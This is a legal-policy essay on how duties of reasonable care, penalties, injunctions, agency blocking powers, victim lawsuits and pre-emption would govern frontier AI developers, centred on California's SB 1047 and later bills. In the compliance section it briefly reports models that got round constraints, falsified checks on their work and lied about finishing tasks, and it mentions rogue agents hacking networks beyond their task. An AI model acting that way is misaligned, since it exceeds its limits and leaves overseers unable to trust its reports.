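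The court also had to consider how well the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks. This gave companies a reason to run tests that might produce embarrassing results, because not running them would count against them. The bill left open how much testing was enough and what a developer had to do about a bad result, since "management" of a risk could mean anything from adding a warning to cancelling the release.

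The four considerations omit the cost of a precaution, which is one side of the Hand formula. Ball complained that the bill ignored trade-offs, such as when a safeguard makes an open-weight model harder to misuse but also less capable. Mowshowitz answered that reasonable care already balances costs against benefits. He is probably right about how a court would have read the bill, because nothing in section 22606(b) prevented a court from considering other factors. Still, a jury given a list of four considerations may give less weight to one that is not listed. Legislators who want courts to consider a safeguard's cost and the benefits it sacrifices should add both to the list.

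### The developer's own estimate of the risk

To comply with the bill, a developer had to estimate the danger its model posed, though the bill did not specify a probability of disaster. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

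The developer also had to send the Attorney General a statement, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first releasing the model and every year afterwards. The statement had to assess the nature and magnitude of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them even if the developer followed it.

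These two assessments correspond roughly to the loss and the probability in the Hand formula. In the earlier example of the $20 million safeguard, if the developer's statement put the chance of the accident at 1%, far above the break-even point, even with its protocol in place, a lawyer could ask in court why the company had not bought the safeguard. If the statement put the chance at one in a million, the lawyer would look for test results or staff messages that suggested a higher figure.

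The legislature named no probability, but the developer would have estimated one in writing before any court did, soon after release at the latest. Ball warned that this statement "can and will be used against" developers, particularly those of open-weight models, who would have to admit that their safeguards were weaker. That risk is real, but the statement could also help a developer, because a well-supported estimate made before an accident is good evidence of what a reasonable company could have foreseen at the time.

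The bill required "an assessment" without asking for a figure. A cautious legal department would probably have written that the remaining risk was low, which would have been of little use to a court. A drafter who wants a usable estimate should require a range of probabilities, the period they cover and the evidence behind them.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

SB 1047 began with a more demanding test. Wiener and the committees replaced it in stages during 2024.

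| Version | What the developer had to show |
|---|---|
| March | To avoid most of the bill's safeguards, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety |
| June | That its protocol gave "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| August | That it took reasonable care to avoid producing such a model |

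The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March version, which called the first of these a "positive safety determination". The developer had to decide before training whether it could make one, and certify it under penalty of perjury. By June it had become a "limited duty exemption", which required reasonable assurance that the model would have no hazardous capability. The Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer could not test a model it had not yet trained. The Assembly committee removed the exemption, partly because of this objection and partly because it saw little sense in fully exempting any of the largest models. It kept reasonable assurance as the test for protocols.

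The bill defined reasonable assurance only as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". Opponents nevertheless said that developers would have to prove their models safe, and a group of Caltech researchers called the necessary confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) partly blames this misreading for the change to reasonable care. Calvin gave a different reason, writing that the new phrase put the focus on testing and reducing risk because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm.

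Assurance is a level of confidence in the result, while care concerns the developer's conduct. The difference matters most when nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. A developer that could not find good evidence either way would have struggled to give reasonable assurance. Under reasonable care, it could have gone ahead if it had investigated properly and taken sensible precautions, and whoever sued would have had to prove that it had not. The August amendment therefore moved much of the burden of scientific uncertainty from the developer to the person suing it, although the ban on unreasonable risk remained.

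Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called reasonable care a more relaxed standard. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reported that some advocates saw the change as part of a watered-down compromise. Brookings expected less rigorous safety but more legal certainty, because courts have centuries of experience with reasonable care. Eight days after Wiener announced the change, the Chamber was still warning that developers would be liable if they failed "to guarantee against harmful uses", although the bill no longer came close to requiring such a guarantee.

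### Clarifying the law or adding to it

California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". SB 1047's supporters relied heavily on this existing duty. The sponsors' summary claimed that the bill "provides more clarity than existing tort law", and Brookings agreed that it largely clarified what reasonable care meant for frontier developers. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* argued that AI developers were already liable if they behaved negligently.

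They were right about the standard of care, but the bill also added duties. Ordinary negligence law does not oblige a company to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor or send the state an assessment of how its plan might fail. Mowshowitz thought this transparency was the main thing the bill added. SB 1047 also made failing to take reasonable care a violation even if nobody was hurt, though the state's remedies before any harm were limited. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, wrote that the bill mostly clarified the steps needed to meet an existing standard but would have broadened the state's authority over companies that refused to test.

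Ball considered the bill a dramatic change, because the software industry has long relied on broad waivers of liability. But a waiver in a software licence binds only the people who accept the licence, not a stranger who dies in an attack on a power grid, so developers were already more exposed to claims from third parties than Ball's argument suggests. The bill still went further than existing law on waivers, by voiding any contract term that waived liability for violating the bill or shifted that liability to users.

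Section 22608 also made the new duties "cumulative" with existing ones. Complying with SB 1047 would not have protected a developer from an ordinary negligence claim, and victims could have used the published protocols and audits as evidence. The promised clarity was limited because a company deciding how much to spend on safety would have known which documents a court would examine, but not how much care the court would expect.

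### The veto

Governor Newsom of California vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. He wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

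The objection about smaller models was valid. If researchers had shown that a $30 million model could help design a pathogen, the state agency could not have extended the law to cover it. The Chamber had similarly complained that size is a poor measure of danger. A definition based on capability would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it.

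Newsom's veto message does not mention reasonable care, the four considerations or the ban on unreasonable risk. Its closest criticism of the care standard is that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection to treating all uses of a large model alike applies more strongly to the fixed duties than to the duty of care, because a model that only summarises emails would still have needed a protocol and a yearly audit, but the precautions that count as reasonable depend on the danger.

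Newsom also refused to accept a law that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain the phrase, but he cited work by the federal AI Safety Institute on national security risks and by state agencies on threats to infrastructure. Such work could help legislators decide which models to cover, but it would be less likely to settle the probability of a catastrophe. Kohler and Klaus argued that in the next debate, opponents should state how severe, likely and imminent they expect the harms to be, and supporters should state how far they are prepared to restrict development.

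In vetoing the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, so the veto did not endorse waiting for a disaster and then suing. He then convened a group of experts on frontier models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not impose a general duty of reasonable care.

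## Choosing who enforces the duty, and whether before or after harm

Even if a statute requires "reasonable care," the risk may be judged before a disaster, or by someone other than a court. If the Attorney General can sue before any harm has occurred, a judge has to estimate the danger in advance. If an agency can block a release, its officials make the estimate, and a court may only check that they had grounds for it. Legislators have tried or proposed four kinds of enforcement for AI developers.

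| Kind of enforcement | Who first judges the risk | When | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General sues over a duty of care | A judge or jury | After harm, or earlier if the statute allows | The developer's safety plan and test records, plus the accident if there has been one |
| Attorney General enforces disclosure | The developer | Before release | The developer's own tests |
| Agency can block a model | Officials | Before release | Tests by the company, outside auditors or the government |
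| Victims sue | A judge or jury | After harm | The accident, and internal records that the court orders the developer to hand over |

### Penalties under SB 1047

Only the state's Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaching SB 1047's duty of care, although victims would have kept their ordinary right to sue for negligence. As the California Legislature passed it, the bill capped the civil penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and at 30% for any later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million.

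These penalties depend on what the model cost rather than the damage it did, so they are small next to the harms the bill was meant to prevent. In the earlier example, a $20 million safeguard would prevent a $10 billion accident. A developer that feared only a $10 million penalty would not buy the safeguard even if it were certain of the accident. With a $1 billion model, the penalty would be $100 million, and the developer would buy the safeguard only if it put the chance of the accident above 20%, a hundred times the break-even probability of 0.2%.

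The Attorney General could also have recovered damages, including punitive damages, without a cap. But the bill did not specify whose losses the damages would cover, how the money would reach victims, or how to count violations. If a developer left out three safeguards, a court might have found one violation or three, so the maximum penalty on a $100 million model could have been $10 million or $70 million.

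The state could have sought a penalty for any violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that amounted to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", even without a critical harm. It could therefore have sued over a near miss, such as a cyberattack that did $1 million of damage but could easily have shut down a power grid. Weil wants courts to penalise near misses heavily, and this provision would have let them start, although the penalty was tied to the wrong quantity.

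Under the act, only the Attorney General, an elected official, could have enforced the duty. An Attorney General who regarded AI catastrophe as science fiction could have declined to bring any cases.

### Going to court before any harm

The "imminent risk or threat" wording would have let the state seek penalties before an accident. It is ambiguous because "imminent" may describe both "risk" and "threat" or only "risk". If it describes only "risk", any threat to public safety would be enough. The Attorney General could also have asked for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, over any violation of the act, whether or not it posed an imminent risk.

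In its August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic accepted that legislators had greatly narrowed pre-harm enforcement, but objected that the Attorney General could still use injunctions to enforce the entire bill before any harm occurred. It called this power "a vector for overreach". It had a similar concern about the yearly audits, in which auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care, under regulations written by a state agency. An auditor might therefore have been the first outsider to judge whether a developer was careful enough. Anthropic did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement, but it worried that the wording was unclear.

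A judge could have issued many injunctions without estimating the disputed probability of catastrophe, such as an order requiring a company that had published no protocol to publish one. An injunction against releasing a model would have been much harder to decide on, because the judge would have had to determine whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

California's courts already have a test for such requests, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute about a hazardous-waste site. The test applies when a public body asks for a preliminary injunction under a law that provides for one. If the public body will probably win at trial, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, the judge has to compare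 the two harms. A frontier developer might well be able to show this, since it could lose its lead over rivals if it were delayed by a few months.

Suppose the Attorney General asks for a one-month delay so the developer can install a safeguard against the $10 billion accident. The delay costs $50 million, so it is worth imposing if the chance of the accident is above 0.5%. The engineer from the earlier example puts that chance at one in a million, and the critic puts it at one in a hundred. A judge who is 99% confident in the engineer should estimate the chance at about one in 10,000. The expected loss is then about $1 million, so the judge should refuse the injunction. To grant it, the judge would have to think the critic about as likely to be right as the engineer.

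When a lawsuit is brought before any harm has occurred, the judge has to settle the dispute over catastrophe risk that the legislature left open, without the evidence that an accident would provide. The argument for allowing these lawsuits anyway is that a court can do little after an irreversible disaster.

A drafter who wants courts to consider the probability of catastrophe only after harm occurs can limit earlier lawsuits to fixed duties, such as publishing a plan, hiring an auditor and reporting incidents. But then the state could not stop a company that had met those duties from releasing a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous.

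### Disclosure without a duty of care

SB 53, which California adopted a year after the veto, is close to that limited version. It has applied since January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a kind the act specifies.

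The developer chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, and the act does not require those thresholds to be reasonable. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if the company fails to publish a framework, breaks its own framework, hides an incident or misleads the public. For a $100 million model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

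A court could still have to consider the probability of a catastrophe. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company announced that its new model posed a negligible risk and its own test results suggested otherwise, a judge might have to decide how low an estimate a reasonable company could have given. A company can reduce this legal risk by making vaguer statements.

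New York came closer to keeping a ban on dangerous releases. In June 2025 legislators passed the RAISE Act, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the resulting amendments removed the ban.

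| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans releases that pose an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |

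The ban was the clause that might have required a New York judge to estimate the danger before any harm occurred. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, but the office will not license models.

Neither California's law nor New York's includes a general duty of care, yet both leave more of the risk judgment to courts after harm than SB 1047 would have. Ordinary negligence law still applies in both states. If a model causes a disaster, a jury can decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and can compare what the company did with its published safety framework. No official has to decide beforehand whether the framework is adequate. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the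 office cannot stop a company from using a model.

### An agency that can block a model

In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Senate Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (the leading Democrat in the talks) were negotiating a federal duty of care with much stronger enforcement. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the proposal would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". It would also let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

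Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added that the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. What would count as reasonable was unclear. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that the negotiators had published no text and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

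This plan also used the language of reasonable care, but unlike in a negligence claim, the developer would have had the burden of proof, and the secretary would have decided before release, based on tests.

A court reviewing the secretary's decision might never estimate the probability itself. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), environmental groups challenged the federal nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation. The Supreme Court sided with the regulator and held that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". A forecast of what an untested AI model might do would probably qualify. Judges applying this approach to a blocked model would ask whether the secretary had considered the evidence and given a rational explanation. The decision could pass that test whether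 the secretary put the risk at 1% or 0.01%.

Legislators can give the courts a larger role by making the government sue before it can block a release. A judge would decide whether the model was unsafe, and the model could stay on the market in the meantime unless the judge ordered otherwise. If the government can block first and the company has to sue, a delay of several months harms the company even if it wins.

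An agency can also fail to act. The commerce secretary answers to the president, and President Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate, suggesting he would not sign a bill with new rules. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks were at a standstill by the end of the month. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the November election.

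The idea of blocking models has outlasted those talks. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, and the Senate negotiators' draft was not one of them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a bipartisan House draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
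- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before each release of an advanced model.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would rely on independent organisations to verify safety and would set no binding federal standards.

A separate House bill would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

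Legislators who vote for a standard such as "unacceptably dangerous" or "too dangerous" avoid naming a probability, just as SB 1047's supporters did. They leave the question to an official instead of a jury. The official can act in time to prevent a disaster and can compare models from several companies, but has to decide without knowing whether an accident would have followed. If the official blocks a safe model, nobody may ever find out that the decision was wrong.

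Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Until then, the risk from an ordinary release would still be left mostly to the developer and, if something went wrong, the courts.

### Lawsuits by victims

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but there are good reasons to doubt whether existing US law covers harm done by "rogue" AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and sometimes do things nobody asked for. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that experts have this doubt.

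The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. But an AI agent might break into a hospital's network while working on an unrelated task, without the developer or the user intending it. The hospital could sue for negligence instead, but courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. A cyberattack that closed a port for a month could likewise cause nearby companies $500 million in purely financial losses.

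In the autumn of 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). The senators argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Hawley had argued for the idea at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that his call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House.

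A week later, Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

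Both liability proposals could give courts early cases about smaller harms, but few of those cases would offer guidance on bioweapons. A hacked company also has a stronger reason to sue than an Attorney General with a limited budget.

The test for liability in such a law determines how much of the risk judgment falls to courts. If the victim must prove a lack of reasonable care, a jury has to decide how much danger the developer should have foreseen. If the developer is liable whenever its agent breaks into a computer, the court doesn't have to estimate a probability, and the developer bears the cost of its own misjudgment. Criminal liability is harder to establish, because prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt and serious crimes usually require intent or recklessness. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that an executive consciously ignored a danger if experts' estimates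 of it differed by orders of magnitude.

Potential victims can rarely sue before harm occurs. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), journalists and human rights workers feared that the government would intercept their communications. The Supreme Court dismissed their case because the threatened injury was not "certainly impending". Somebody who sued in federal court to stop the release of a model would face the same obstacle, and would have to address the disputed probability of harm before the court would hear the case. For this reason, laws that allow enforcement before harm usually give the power to a public official. A statute can also let both officials and victims sue, as the AI LEAD Act, a Senate proposal, would do for federal and state attorneys general and victims, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary.

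### Federal laws that could keep cases out of court

Most negligence law is state law, which Congress can override, or "pre-empt". Whether victims can still sue can depend on the exact wording of the federal statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter approved by the Food and Drug Administration burst in a patient's artery during heart treatment. A federal statute barred states from adding "requirements" for such devices. The Supreme Court held that a duty of reasonable care was one of these requirements, so the patient's negligence claim failed. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller killed a woman who had fallen overboard. The federal boating statute overrode any state "law or regulation" on boat safety equipment but preserved common-law liability, and the Court let her husband's claim proceed.

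Several AI proposals from 2026 raise the question of whether a federal override of state law would also block negligence claims. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. In return for the override, the largest developers would have to publish and follow safety plans and submit to audits. Those that failed to comply would face civil penalties and injunctions, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Federal penalties do not compensate victims, so if the override covered negligence claims, people harmed during those three years could be left with nothing. The Senate negotiators also planned to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.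 If that had covered negligence claims, state juries could not have heard cases about some of the worst critical harms.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, released in March, is more carefully worded on this point. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft would impose a federal duty of care and override some state AI laws, but would not pre-empt any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". Ordinary negligence is part of the common law, so a drafter who wants courts to keep deciding these cases should include a similar clause and mention negligence by name.

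In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reported that the bill would apply only to risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. If only Commerce could stop a model, a state attorney general could not seek the kind of injunction that worried Anthropic in 2024.

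Pre-emption has since lost support. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues discussed in December would override stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

A misuse shield, which protects a company from liability when somebody else uses its product to commit a crime, is narrower than pre-emption but could matter just as much. Congress gave gun manufacturers such a shield in 2005, with exceptions such as when a manufacturer knowingly breaks the laws on gun sales. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress bar states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. "Penalise" might refer only to fines or might also cover damages, so Congress would have to clarify it. If it covered damages, the recommendation would conflict with the White House's later preference for lawsuits, at least when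 a criminal had used the model.

Many of the disasters in SB 1047's definition of critical harm could involve a human criminal, such as a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen. A shield from liability for criminal misuse would let the developer ignore these cases when deciding which safeguards to buy. Suppose the $10 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and nine-tenths of that chance comes from deliberate misuse. Without a shield, the developer expects to pay $100 million in damages, so it buys the $20 million safeguard. A shield would cut the expected damages to $10 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer would not buy it.

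A liability shield limited to developers that took reasonable care would do little for them except perhaps end some lawsuits sooner, because they are not liable for negligence anyway. A shield that applies regardless of care mainly protects companies that a jury would have found careless.

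## Complying with a duty that no court has yet interpreted

A developer has to interpret a duty of reasonable care before anyone enforces it. Suppose a company has finished training a model and wants to release it in three months. Its lawyers can explain the Hand formula, but they cannot point to a judgment that applies it to a catastrophe involving a frontier model. The company still has to decide which harms to test for, what result would stop the release, how much to spend on safeguards and what to write down.

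### Four decisions before a release

The law gives the most guidance on which harms a company should consider. Courts generally ask whether the company could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about autonomous AI agents, argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because its agent caused harm in a novel or obscure way. A company that never tested for cyberattacks would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that the particular attack was new.

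The developer can also find out what its rivals worry about. Ramakrishnan cites a report from May 2026 in which AI companies told METR, an independent evaluator, that their models had got round constraints, falsified checks on their work and lied to users about finishing tasks. No frontier developer can now plausibly call such behaviour unforeseeable. He adds that negligence covers models a company uses only internally and models stolen because of poor security, so the developer cannot leave its tests until the release date.

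Liability for financial and emotional harms is less certain, because courts often reject negligence claims for them. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow such claims when an AI agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer. A developer whose model will be in use for years has to guess whether courts will allow them.

Reasonable care is much less helpful for deciding which test results should stop a release. Tests measure what a model can do, while the Hand formula requires the probability of harm. Suppose tests show that the model raises an attacker's chance of making a working pathogen by one percentage point. If one serious attacker a decade would use the model, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. If ten a year would use it, it adds nearly 10 percentage points. Testing the model cannot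 establish how many attackers there are, and the word "reasonable" does not specify how much risk is too much.

The developer has options between releasing the model to everyone and cancelling it. Ramakrishnan says Anthropic and OpenAI have given powerful models to selected users first, so that organisations running critical infrastructure could repair weaknesses before attackers had access to the same models. After a disaster, a lawyer would ask why another developer had not done this. A developer that publishes a model's weights has fewer options, because it cannot recall the weights. Brookings reported in 2024 that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A careful open-weight developer should therefore test the model without its safeguards, because an attacker would use that version.

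A developer can use the Hand formula to decide how much to spend on safeguards, but the formula doesn't supply the probability of harm. For a disputed safeguard, like the $20 million one in the earlier example, the developer has to rely on its own estimate. It can at least start with the safeguards that prevent the most harm per dollar, and look closely at any that a comparable rival already uses.

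A worrying memo or test result can later help a plaintiff, so deciding what to write down is awkward, and developers may be tempted not to look for problems. To counter that temptation, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that injured someone and failed to investigate or disclose the harm.

Even without such a law, keeping no records is a poor strategy. A company that rejected a safeguard for a good reason needs evidence of that reason, especially for jurors who may think the disaster was obvious beforehand because they know it happened. The most useful record would list the options the company considered, what each would have cost, the range of probabilities its staff gave and why it made its choice.

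### The vagueness objection

Opponents of SB 1047 thought a developer could not make these decisions with any confidence. Brookings quotes several of them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, said the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them "predict every possible use of their model". The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that it would expose new developers to "severe penalties" while "demanding substantial upfront investment". Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", which would have meant it applied to small companies that adapt open-weight models.

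Much of this criticism was wrong about the bill. As Brookings explains, the cost thresholds exempted small developers, and a perjury conviction would have required a deliberate lie. Legislators removed the perjury clause anyway. Reasonable care also does not require anyone to predict every use of a product.

A general-purpose model has more uses than its developer can list. The developer must pay for safeguards now, though a jury may decide years later whether they were the right ones. It could take the best advice available, spend what it competently judged to be enough, and still lose in court. Fathom, a non-profit that supports independent certification of AI developers, sympathises with the juror who must judge what was reasonable ten years earlier in "a very messy and very nascent field". AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without technical expertise could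 make pivotal decisions about how AI develops. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, argues that courts will struggle to establish fault while the industry has no clear standards.

A US court can strike down a law as unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. A reasonable-care duty would probably survive such a challenge. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that federal antitrust law was too vague for criminal cases, even though the law banned only unreasonable restraints of trade. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes pointed out that people often have to guess how a jury will later judge a matter of degree. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court said it was more tolerant of vagueness in economic regulation and in laws with civil penalties, partly because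 businesses can study the law before they act.

SB 1047 would have imposed civil penalties on companies that could afford excellent lawyers, which probably weakened any argument that it was unconstitutionally vague. Open-weight developers might have had a better argument, because courts are stricter about vague laws that could deter speech, and some federal courts have treated computer code as speech. But even if a law is constitutional, a company may still be unsure how to comply with it.

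The usual reply to the practical complaint is that every business already owes this duty. Mowshowitz suspects that some developers think they should be exempt. He also argues that they would like the alternatives less, since the government could prescribe every test or make them strictly liable. He and Brookings are right that SB 1047 did not create the uncertainty. The veto left the duty in place, without the bill's list of what a court should consider.

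The reply does not show that the uncertainty is harmless. A frontier developer owes the same duty as a trucking company, but it lacks the thousands of verdicts that make the trucking company's duty predictable.

### Too much care or too little

Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that vague duties can make companies too careless as well as too cautious, although critics of such duties usually fear too much caution. They made the argument in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and formalized it in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a Federal Trade Commission working paper that led to a journal article in 1986.

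Suppose a company spends c on care. Let p be the chance of an accident, L the loss it would cause, and q the chance that a court would find the company negligent afterwards. If the company can pay, the two costs to compare are:

Cost to society = c + p × L

Cost to the company = c + q × p × L

Spending more on care lowers both the chance of an accident (p) and the chance that the company is held liable if one happens (q), and these effects distort the company's choice of care in opposite directions. Society gets the whole benefit of a lower p, but the company gets only the fraction q of it, because it might have escaped liability anyway. This encourages too little care. A lower q makes the company less likely to pay for the accidents that still happen. Society gains nothing from that, since somebody still bears the loss, so this encourages too much care.

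Here is an example with three levels of care and a $10 billion accident. The percentages in brackets are the chances that a court would find the company negligent after an accident.

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Cost to society | Cost to company, strict courts | Cost to company, lenient courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.4% | $40 million | $50 million | $50 million (100%) | $22 million (30%) |
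| $20 million | 0.2% | $20 million | $40 million | $30 million (50%) | $24 million (20%) |
| $25 million | 0.19% | $19 million | $44 million | $26.9 million (10%) | $26.9 million (10%) |

Spending $20 million is best for society. If the company knew that courts required exactly that, it would spend $20 million and owe nothing after an accident.

If courts are strict but unpredictable, the company's total costs are lowest when it spends $25 million on precautions. The last $5 million prevents only $1 million of expected harm, but it cuts the company's expected damages by $8.1 million because a court is much less likely to hold the company liable. If courts are lenient, the company's costs are lowest when it spends $10 million. Spending another $10 million would prevent $20 million of expected harm but save the company only $8 million in damages.

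Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, concludes that too much care is more likely than too little unless courts' views vary greatly. Calfee and Craswell identify an exception that could matter for AI. If the best level of care removes nearly all the risk, a company has little expected liability left to avoid by doing more, so too little care becomes more likely. They also find that a risk-averse company has a stronger reason to take too much care.

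Two changes to the example weaken the claim that vagueness would frighten AI developers into excessive care. If the company can pay only $1 billion, the three levels of care cost it $14 million, $21 million and about $25.2 million under the strict courts, so it chooses the lowest. It also chooses the lowest if it can pay in full but believes that every accident probability in the table is 100 times too high. Its expected damages are then at most $400,000, so no ruling it fears would justify spending another $10 million on care. Legal uncertainty therefore puts the most pressure on developers that take the danger seriously and have enough money to lose, and little on sceptical ones.

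The pressure towards too much care also depends on how courts calculate damages. Schwartz reports that the legal scholars Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan argue that a negligent company should pay only for harm that proper care would have prevented. Kahan's example is a cricket ground with a ten-foot fence when the court thinks it needed an eleven-foot one. The owner should pay only for balls that flew between ten and eleven feet high, because higher balls would have cleared either fence.

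If the company in the table spent $20 million and a court thought it should have spent $25 million, the missing care would have prevented only one in 20 of the remaining accidents. The company would expect to pay at most $1 million for those, so it would not spend another $5 million to avoid the bill. Working out which accidents more care would have prevented is harder with AI than with fences, because it is hard to know what another month of testing would have found. Schwartz thinks courts often ignore this question when it is difficult and make the careless party pay for everything.

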